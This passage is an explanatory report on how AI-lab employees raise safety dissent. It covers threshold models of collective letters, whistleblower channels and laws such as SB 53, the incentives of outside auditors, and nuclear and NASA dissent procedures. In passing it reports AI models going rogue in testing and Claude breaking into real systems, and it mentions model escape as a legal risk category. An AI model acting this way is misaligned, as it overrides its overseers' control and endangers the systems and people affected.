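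Even senior people may find it easier to take a stand on another company's dispute than on their own company's. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes persuading Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign a court brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon. The researcher also asked Dean to use his influence to stop Google's own military deal, but doesn't think he did. Dean may have objected to the deal in private, but he put his name only to the brief.

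### Why support can appear suddenly

A company can go from almost no visible dissent to hundreds of signatures without anyone changing their mind. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

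Granovetter's main example was a riot, but a letter works the same way. If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, up to 99, the employee with threshold 0 signs first, and then the employee with threshold 1 signs. Their two signatures lead the employee with threshold 2 to sign, and so on until all 100 have signed.

If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one employee would sign, nobody would be willing to be second, and the letter would end with a single name. Yet the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a staff survey would find almost no difference between the two groups.

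If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and a share r has signed so far, then F(r) will have signed at the next step. Signing stops when F(r) = r. With the original thresholds, 1% of employees sign first, then F(1%) = 2%, then 3%, and so on. After the change, F(1%) is only 1%, so signing stops there.

An executive would probably take the letter with one name as the work of a single malcontent and the letter with 100 names as a revolt by the whole staff. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous" to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

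Real letters are probably less fragile than his example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. If one employee in the stalled group signed on impulse, there would be two names, enough for anyone with a threshold of 2 to sign, and eventually all 100 employees would. Macy and Evtushenko also studied groups whose members act together despite caring little about the result. A long list of names therefore doesn't prove that the signers feel strongly, as the staff letter of November 2023 had already suggested.

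Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for going on strike because they are easier to punish. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be an employee whose visa depends on the job, or one who would lose a lot of unvested stock by leaving.

### Signing in secret, or on condition

Anonymous signing makes joining less risky, so it should lower people's thresholds. Suppose it lowers every threshold above 0 in the stalled group by one. The two employees who were waiting for two names now each need only one, so they both sign, and everyone else follows.

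People have to believe a letter's signature count. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" verified signatures while letting signers withhold their names. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their statement that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies worked only if "none of us know where the others stand". A verified count helps employees know where others stand. But managers who read an anonymous list can't tell whether they might lose their best researchers or a few interns, so each anonymous signature probably puts less pressure on them than a named one.

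In a conditional pledge, people agree to be named only if enough others are named too. In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Matthew Cashman (2026) analyses a version in which organisers keep the signatures secret until a set number of people have signed, then publish them all at once. If too few people sign, nobody learns who did.

Suppose the stalled group sets the number at 50. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can now sign safely, because their name will appear with at least 49 others or not at all. Exactly 50 employees have thresholds that low, so the organisers publish 50 names. The employee with threshold 50 then signs, and the remaining 49 follow one by one.

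An anonymous poll wouldn't have the same effect, because employees might learn from it that most of their colleagues agree and still not want to be among the first five to sign a public letter.

Cashman's results come from a mathematical model, and the advantage of signing conditionally over speaking openly can be small. In one of his examples, conditions have to reach 0.643 on his scale before undecided people will speak openly, and 0.618 before they will sign conditionally. The number of signatures required also has to be high enough to protect signers but low enough to reach. Signers have to trust the organisers not to leak the names if too few people sign, and some people might sign in bad faith and disown the letter once it appears.

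*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes that employees go beyond signing letters and agree to stop work. Researchers would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. The author left both numbers open and hoped someone else would run the project.

Making this promise is much riskier than signing a letter. Participants could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. If the promise requires N people at every lab, too few participants at one lab could prevent the whole stoppage. Without that requirement, less trusted labs could keep working and overtake those that stopped. One commenter estimated that the labs they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders.

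### Do scarce researchers have bargaining power?

The Maven signers warned Google in 2018 that the project would damage its ability to compete for talent. That threat should be stronger at a frontier lab today. An OpenAI investor says in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. Competition for the most sought-after people has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

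The clearest recent example concerns a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). By the end of September 2026, he had told staff that he had no plans to pay the second half. He called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, credits the employees with his change of plan.

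OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from opposing such laws.

OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate, "but what ultimately drives our policy positions" is what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. The Hugging Face attack and Astra's Critical rating make this plausible. The two explanations also overlap, because researchers are usually the first to see what the technology can do.

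There are other possible causes:

- Voters and politicians had become more hostile to AI, and Curi's sources say that companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence it.
- A campaign called QuitGPT claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Brockman had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump.
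- The midterm elections were only five weeks away when Brockman's decision became public, so a second donation would have had less time to make a difference.

The employees probably did influence the donation, because Brockman explained himself to them and the messages show that they had objected. Their influence on the bills is harder to judge. Neither example tests their power much, though. Cancelling the donation saved Brockman $25 million and cost OpenAI nothing directly. A better test would be a case in which researchers wanted something expensive for the company. The closest example is the Pentagon contracts, where the employees mostly lost.

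Google employees who spoke to Nolan about those contracts thought their influence had shrunk since 2018. Layoffs had made people more cautious. After Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder, and some staff didn't know about the new deal. Google could also point out that nearly all its competitors had accepted similar terms.

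This doesn't necessarily contradict Curi, who was writing about a small elite. Ten top researchers could have more influence than 600 engineers if they are more likely to leave and more expensive to replace. To use invented figures, suppose 600 engineers sign a letter, and each has a 1% chance of leaving and would cost $1 million to replace. Ignoring them has an expected cost of $6 million. If ten top researchers each have a 20% chance of leaving and would cost $100 million to replace, ignoring them has an expected cost of $200 million.

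Even elite employees have limited influence. On 1 October, a day after news of Brockman's donation, OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers. Curi took this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent, though OpenAI denies that dissent was the reason.

Some employees have decided that letters are not enough. In spring 2026, Google DeepMind staff in the UK voted to unionise (Fortune, 2026). According to Lovely, they want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. If Google refuses, they are considering "research strikes", in which they would keep making minor updates but hold back work that would significantly improve Gemini, Google's main AI model. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* points out that strikers, unlike people who resign, would keep their bargaining power. But managers who suspect a secret slowdown may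 stop trusting employees who raise ordinary concerns.

Lovely thinks AI workers should use their power soon, because AI that can automate research would replace them. If that is right, researchers will have the least power at the moment the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* fear most.

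## Where can an employee take a concern that management has rejected?

An employee who disagrees with her manager about one test of one model needs someone above her manager, or outside the company, to look at the evidence. A petition can't settle the disagreement, however many people sign it, because only a few colleagues know enough about the test to have an opinion.

Suppose Ruth, whose hacking test ran out of time while the model's score was still rising, works at OpenAI in San Francisco. She tells her manager that the test was too weak to support a release, and her manager disagrees. Before the test, both thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, and both assume that a harmless model would always pass. Ruth thinks the test would catch a dangerous model only 30% of the time, so the model's pass lowers her estimate to about 7%. Her manager thinks it would catch one 95%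 of the time and ends up at about 0.6%. They disagree about how good the test was, but neither has broken a rule or hidden anything.

These are Ruth's options in December 2026:

| Where she takes it | Can she stay anonymous? | Must anyone answer? | What protects her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager and ordinary meetings | No | No | Company policy, and California law if her report qualifies |
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Yes | OpenAI tells her when its review ends; California requires monthly updates if her report qualifies | The same, plus her anonymity |
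| California's Attorney General | Not guaranteed, but her report stays out of public records | No | California law if her report qualifies |
| An outside auditor | Only if the auditor agrees | No | Little, unless OpenAI has authorised the conversation |
| A journalist | Only if the journalist agrees | No | Very little |

### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI safety concerns" like Ruth's. OpenAI asks staff to start with ordinary research and launch discussions. If those fail, staff can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. OpenAI says it cannot identify an anonymous sender but can still exchange messages with them. Ruth may not stay anonymous for long, though, because few people know that the test ran out of time, and her manager has just heard her complain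 about it.

Compliance and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information, but Compliance doesn't decide whether Ruth is right. It may conclude that both conditions are met, or choose to pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

This could help Ruth a lot if leadership never heard about the rising score, because the review would reveal it. If leadership knew about the score and accepted the risk, the review would probably end there. OpenAI warns staff in the policy that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

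OpenAI has stricter procedures for misconduct reports than for safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and it may check for retaliation after some complaints. It sets no deadlines for safety concerns and says that its review of them is not a formal investigation. The company explains that these concerns need a lot of context and that people can disagree about them in good faith. That is true of Ruth's case, but a launch date makes a deadline more important.

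OpenAI forbids retaliation for either kind of report, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. But Ruth may not be able to enforce a promise in a company policy. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, points out that such policies don't create legal rights by themselves.

At Anthropic, Ruth would have to decide which channel fits her concern. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that the published policy behind the anonymous channel is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate rules. Ruth could raise any doubt about the test in the forum. To use the anonymous channel, she would need to argue that a test this weak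 breached the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, graded nine companies' reporting policies on 29 features for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It used published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. The scores below are out of 10.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
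|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The small differences between the top three mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the policy it was grading describes this. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But OpenAI has the best score for investigations partly because of deadlines that don't apply to safety concerns like Ruth's.

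Only Google received any credit for letting employees appeal against the outcome of an investigation, and it got half marks. None of the companies assessed received credit for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking how many reporters suffer retaliation. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual statistics on their reporting systems, so a large company can do this.

Policies are also a weak guide to how a company behaves. The institute's reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They criticized Meta most, because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta told the institute that it was developing a new process for AI risks, in which all reports would go to its Chief AI Officer and others. A complaint about a release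 could therefore reach the executive responsible for it.

### Does California law protect her?

California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. Its special protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who tests models for dangerous hacking skills almost certainly counts, but a designer who overhears her concerns probably doesn't. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis.

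The law protects Ruth if she has reasonable cause to believe her information shows either that OpenAI's work carries a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", or that the company has broken the state's rules for frontier developers. She can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, her boss, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't list journalists or outside researchers among the people she can tell.

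A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. But the incident must also involve one of the following: expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The oversight condition matters to Ruth because many people who worry about hacking skills are thinking of criminals who direct the model themselves.

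| What Ruth reports | Does SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|
| The test was too weak to support a release | Probably not, if that is all she says |
| She has evidence that the model could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack unsupervised | Yes, as a danger |
| The model would help criminals who direct each step of an attack | Probably not as a danger |
| OpenAI skipped a test that its legally required framework promises | Yes, as a breach |
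| OpenAI's public report on the model overstates what the test showed | Yes, if she reasonably believes it is materially misleading; a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a breach |

The law therefore covers Ruth as an employee, but it may not protect her complaint. She claims that nobody has shown the model to be safe. She doesn't claim to know that it is dangerous or that OpenAI has broken a rule, and releasing a model on thin evidence is usually legal. Her 7% estimate might count as a substantial danger, but the law sets no percentage, so she can't know before she speaks whether it does.

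Ruth's best route may be through OpenAI's published promises. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must follow its own safety framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework promises thorough tests, she can argue that stopping this one early broke the promise. Vague wording would weaken her argument. Breaking a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*, and not in the framework OpenAI wrote for this law, might not count as a violation.

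If her report qualifies, the law gives her a protection that OpenAI's policy doesn't, because compliance can't keep the report from the board indefinitely. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

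Quarterly reports to directors may arrive too late to affect a release. If directors receive reports every 13 weeks and an employee files one at a random point in that cycle, two weeks before a release, the chance that they see it in time is 2 in 13, or about 15%. The employee could contact the Attorney General immediately, but the Attorney General doesn't have to reply, and SB 53 gives the office no power to block a release.

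If OpenAI dismissed an employee for making a qualifying report, she could sue under the same two-stage test that applies to other California whistleblowers. She could also ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continued. The judge would have to consider whether the retaliation might make her colleagues afraid to speak up.

"A Right to Warn" described this gap in 2024, saying that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). Some lawmakers have tried to narrow the gap. LawAI, which studies law and AI, cites a Colorado bill that would protect reports of a substantial risk to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law". Under that wording, Ruth would not need to find a broken promise, but she would still need to show she had reason to think the risk was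 substantial.

Companies can reasonably argue against going further, because an evaluator's job is to object, and if every technical objection brought legal protection, a lab could hardly dismiss a bad evaluator without risking a lawsuit. A law could instead require the lab to record the objection and have someone other than the manager answer it. That would help Ruth before the release, whereas a retaliation claim helps her only after she has lost her job.

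### Other laws, in force and proposed

New York's original RAISE Act, of December 2025, would have given an employee whose concern management had rejected a stronger legal case. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a dispute about whether the evidence supported a release would also have been a dispute about whether the release was legal. The act also protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns to the company or the state's attorney general. In March 2026 New York removed both the ban and the whistleblower section, so the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower protection of its own.

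Illinois, by contrast, adopted California's whistleblower protections in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger duties on internal reporting among the Act's distinctive features. The Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ruth would face much the same problem in Illinois, because the state copied California's two categories of protected report.

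In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, this protection extends to the EU's AI Act from August 2026. The directive protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if they reported the problem first and nobody took appropriate action in time.

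The EU rules also cover breaches of law, but a weak test is more likely to be a breach there because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. OpenAI's policy for EU staff covers good-faith reports even when it is unclear whether the company broke the law. A colleague of Ruth's in Europe could therefore have a stronger claim about the same test, though OpenAI's EU terms offer little help to Ruth in San Francisco.

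There is no equivalent US federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no progress since then. The bill would let employees who suffer retaliation for reporting AI security problems or legal violations complain to the Department of Labor and then go to court. They could get their jobs back with double back pay, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, also contains a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

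### Do employees trust these channels?

There is little good evidence about whether lab employees know their rights or would use them. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* draws on interviews with current and former staff, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One was uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using an official channel. People who agree to such interviews may be unusually worried, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

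AIWI and Coventry University designed an anonymous survey for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with questions about what stops people speaking up. AIWI plans to publish a report, which may be a better source. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff in such surveys should agree they can raise safety concerns without fear.

SB 53 should at least make covered employees more aware of their rights, since labs must tell them about those rights either by displaying a notice or by writing to them every year. Luskin (2025) welcomes this in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, though she criticises the law. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an anonymised annual report on the employee disclosures the office has reviewed, which could give the public its first idea of how often employees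 use this route.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative suggests that reporting internally may increase the danger of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and others, who found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. The inference is doubtful because most people probably complain internally first. For example, if 950 of 1,000 whistleblowers reported internally and accounted for 90 of 100 retaliation cases, about 9% of internal reporters and 20% of external ones would have suffered retaliation. The research may still be a good reason for an employee to keep a record of what they reported and when.

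The clearest success for an outside channel concerned OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements rather than the risks of a model. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that these agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Grassley obtained their letter and told Sam Altman he was worried that the agreements were stifling disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied trying to prevent such disclosures but decided to publish its reporting policy a few months later.

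The whistleblowers could point to a rule and a document that appeared to break it. Employees who challenged a judgement call have fared worse. OpenAI executives reportedly put speed ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring, and Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning for taking his security memo to the board. Both accounts are incomplete, but neither would encourage Ruth to go over her manager's head.

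### What an outside auditor could do for her

An auditor could investigate the test without Ruth first having to persuade management. On 12 September 2026, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI, according to a letter by Korbak and colleagues. Someone with that access could find the rising score in the test records and run the test for longer. They could also run it on a model known to have the dangerous skills, to see whether the test detects them closer to 30% or 95% of the time. The auditor would report the result under their own name, so Ruth might never have to reveal that she had complained.

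Outside scrutiny can help before the auditor has found anything. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already disclosed three cases of Claude breaking into real systems when it discovered a fourth while gathering material for METR in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and said it found no others as serious.

An employee who takes a concern to an outside auditor needs to be careful, because SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to auditors. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he talked to METR, even though talking to METR was his job. He and two colleagues who were also dismissed worry that the company will use their dismissals as a reason to narrow auditors' access. Labs that want auditors to hear dissent should write into the contract that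 the lab's evaluators may speak to auditors privately about any test.

An audit may also fail to address Ruth's concern. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. If the framework leaves the length of a test to the manager's judgement, the manager can pass the audit and still be wrong about the test. The requirement doesn't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

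California has been slower to require audits. According to a California Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, with the delay meant to give a young industry time to train enough auditors. Lawmakers dropped the requirement before passing the bill. A later California bill, which Curi reports OpenAI belatedly backed, revived it.

The nearest deadlines come from the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

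### When the company hires the auditor

An auditor whom the lab chooses, pays and can dismiss has a reason to go easy on it. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a lab and hopes to keep the work for four more years. If a harsh report makes losing the contract 30 percentage points more likely, it costs the firm $2.4 million in expected fees. A lenient report might carry a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost the firm $10 million, or $0.5 million on average. The firm is financially better off being lenient, and its staff can do this without stating anything false, by examining fewer tests or describing an employee's concern as a matter of professional judgement.

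Labs have some good reasons to want a say in who audits them. An auditor with employee-like access will see secrets that a rival or a foreign government would pay for, and few organisations understand frontier models well enough to audit them. A regulator that assigned auditors at random might choose one that couldn't tell whether Ruth's test was weak.

The lab could keep some say in choosing its auditor without having complete control. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to approve outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, so executives can't simply pick the most agreeable one. DLA Piper describes a federal proposal under which the government would license and oversee auditors while developers continued to hire them. An auditor that could lose its licence would risk more by writing a lenient report. In the example, an honest report would be more profitable for the auditor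 if the expected cost of a lenient one rose above $2.4 million.

The lab's power to dismiss the auditor also needs a limit, because a lab that can end the contract as soon as it sees a bad draft can stop the findings from reaching anyone else. A fixed term would help, as would a duty to send the auditor's unfinished findings to the board and a regulator if the lab ended the contract early. Ruth's concern could then reach them even if her manager rejected it and the lab dismissed the auditor, though the model might already be on sale.

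## What do nuclear regulation, spaceflight and diplomacy do with dissenting experts?

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In October 2026 he resigned after three and a half years at the company and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should work more like nuclear power plants. Nuclear regulators, space engineers and diplomats have spent decades working out how to handle colleagues who dissent, and they have written procedures that a lab could copy.

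### Trial and error

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Such a company releases a product, finds out what goes wrong and fixes it, which is fine as long as each failure is small enough to learn from. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he thinks this approach makes failures inevitable and that the stakes grow as the technology becomes more capable. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing.

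The safety staffer who quit OpenAI didn't blame his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. He complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He doesn't expect new rules and laws to be enough (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He wants labs to do "careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*) and to have several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

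OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin notes that in the same week it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests. This is decent evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but it doesn't answer Robinson's point about speed, because a company that catches one fault may still be moving too fast to catch the next.

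Extra layers of protection also depend on people being willing to contradict one another. If a second reviewer at a lab always accepts the first reviewer's conclusion, the second review adds no protection.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles an objection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's reactors. Its dissent procedures cover its own staff, while workers at the plants have separate protections. The NRC expects informal conversations to settle most disagreements. If they don't, an employee has two formal ways to object.

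An employee can file a non-concurrence against a document that is still a draft. The manager responsible for it must answer the objection but can still sign the document. A Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) challenges a position the agency has already adopted. An employee whose objection fails at the draft stage can raise it again as a DPO.

Suppose Ruth worked at the NRC and thought it had accepted a reactor part on the strength of a weak test. Under the directive that the NRC (2023) approved in July of that year, her DPO would go through these steps:

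1. Ruth submits a form describing the position she disputes, why it matters for safety and what she would do instead. She can name people she would like on the review panel.
2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days, and may spend another 10 trying to get the two sides to agree.
3. The agency sets up a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, one of them from Ruth's list. The chair can't be her boss or her boss's boss, and panel members should, where possible, have had no part in the disputed position.
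4. The panel agrees a written summary of the concerns with Ruth, investigates, and reports within 75 business days.
5. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that adopted the position, decides within 30 business days and explains the decision in writing.
6. Ruth has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. Their decision is final.

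The written summary makes it harder for managers to answer an easier question than the one Ruth asked. The panel is also supposed to ignore her qualifications and possible motives. Most importantly, she doesn't have to claim that anyone broke the law, as she usually would under whistleblower laws. The agency reserves this procedure for differences of opinion and sends allegations of misconduct elsewhere.

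Its main weakness is in the fifth step, because the panel's report is not binding and the person who decides usually runs the office Ruth is criticising. Even after an independent investigation, the people she disagreed with can reject her view, at least until she appeals.

The process is also slow. The targets add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks, for a decision, and the agency allows 77 more for an appeal. If Ruth took all 15 days to file her appeal, it would all take about 45 weeks. Managers may act sooner if the danger looks immediate, and the agency can extend the deadlines for a complicated case.

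When a case closes, NRC staff can read the outcome on an internal website. The dissenter may ask for the file to be made public, and managers decide whether to release it and what to black out. The agency keeps the file for 30 years. These records can also be useful to people outside the agency. In September 2026, while the NRC was revising 47 regulations, senators asked for non-concurrences its staff had filed, in a letter posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026).

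Dissenters sometimes persuade the panel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two such cases at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In one, the panel agreed with an employee that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear plant. In the other, the panel agreed with an employee that the NRC had penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska for things that broke no rule. The second objection was that the agency had been too strict, so a lab that adopted such a procedure should expect some objections to its precautions.

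### Are NRC staff afraid to use it?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids reprisals and gives employees working time to prepare a differing professional opinion, but many still seem reluctant to file one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, reports in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* that only 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern this way.

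Fear explains some of this, but probably not most of it. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* describes a survey in which nearly a fifth of staff expected bad consequences from using the programme, far fewer than the 85% who wouldn't use it. Others may dislike the paperwork, doubt that using the programme would change anything, or prefer to talk to a manager. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that 68% of employees in 2015 said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, while about a third did not say so.

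The most alarming figure, which is also the least reliable, comes from an unredacted study of people who had used the DPO programme. Utility Dive reports that all the study's responses from 2016 described being left out of work activities and passed over for promotion, but the Union of Concerned Scientists concedes that these could all have come from one person.

The agency's own watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General, also found a problem with the procedures for differing views. Its *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) lists them among the three areas with the most room for improvement. The NRC later reviewed the procedures and drew up changes to address the most common complaints, and the 2023 directive added the attempt at a quick settlement. The older surveys can't show whether these changes helped. People were still looking for improvements in June 2025, when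 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the agency's culture with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. One of its four sessions dealt partly with the DPO and concurrence procedures.

### The night before Challenger

Two accidents did much to shape NASA's rules on dissent. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, joined a teleconference with NASA managers. The forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to hold back the burning gas. Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest launch so far.

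NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's team left the call for about half an hour to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

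Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe. NASA's managers treated the launch as the default and the objection as the claim that needed proof, though NASA had not announced a new rule.

The managers could say that the evidence was inconclusive because the engineers relied heavily on the flights where hot gas had damaged O-rings, and one of those had launched at 75°F (24°C). The commission later added the flights with no damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was only about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence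 a little because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data, but the full set of flights would have made the engineers' case much stronger. The teleconference therefore failed partly because the participants didn't put the facts together, as also happens in experiments on group discussion.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can put the facts together in time. Suppose one manager will launch only if the chance of disaster is below 1%, while another will stop only if engineers are 95% sure of disaster. Any estimate in between stops the first manager but not the second. Ruth estimated a 7% chance that her lab's model was dangerous, which would block a release under the first rule but not under the second. Her manager's estimate of 0.6% would allow release under both. The first rule doesn't settle their disagreement, but it makes the release depend on who is right, so finding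 out is worth somebody's time.

NASA's formal safeguards failed. The agency required written approval from its contractor, Thiokol, and received it. In 1985 it had placed a constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, but Mulloy waived it for flight after flight. The commission also found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

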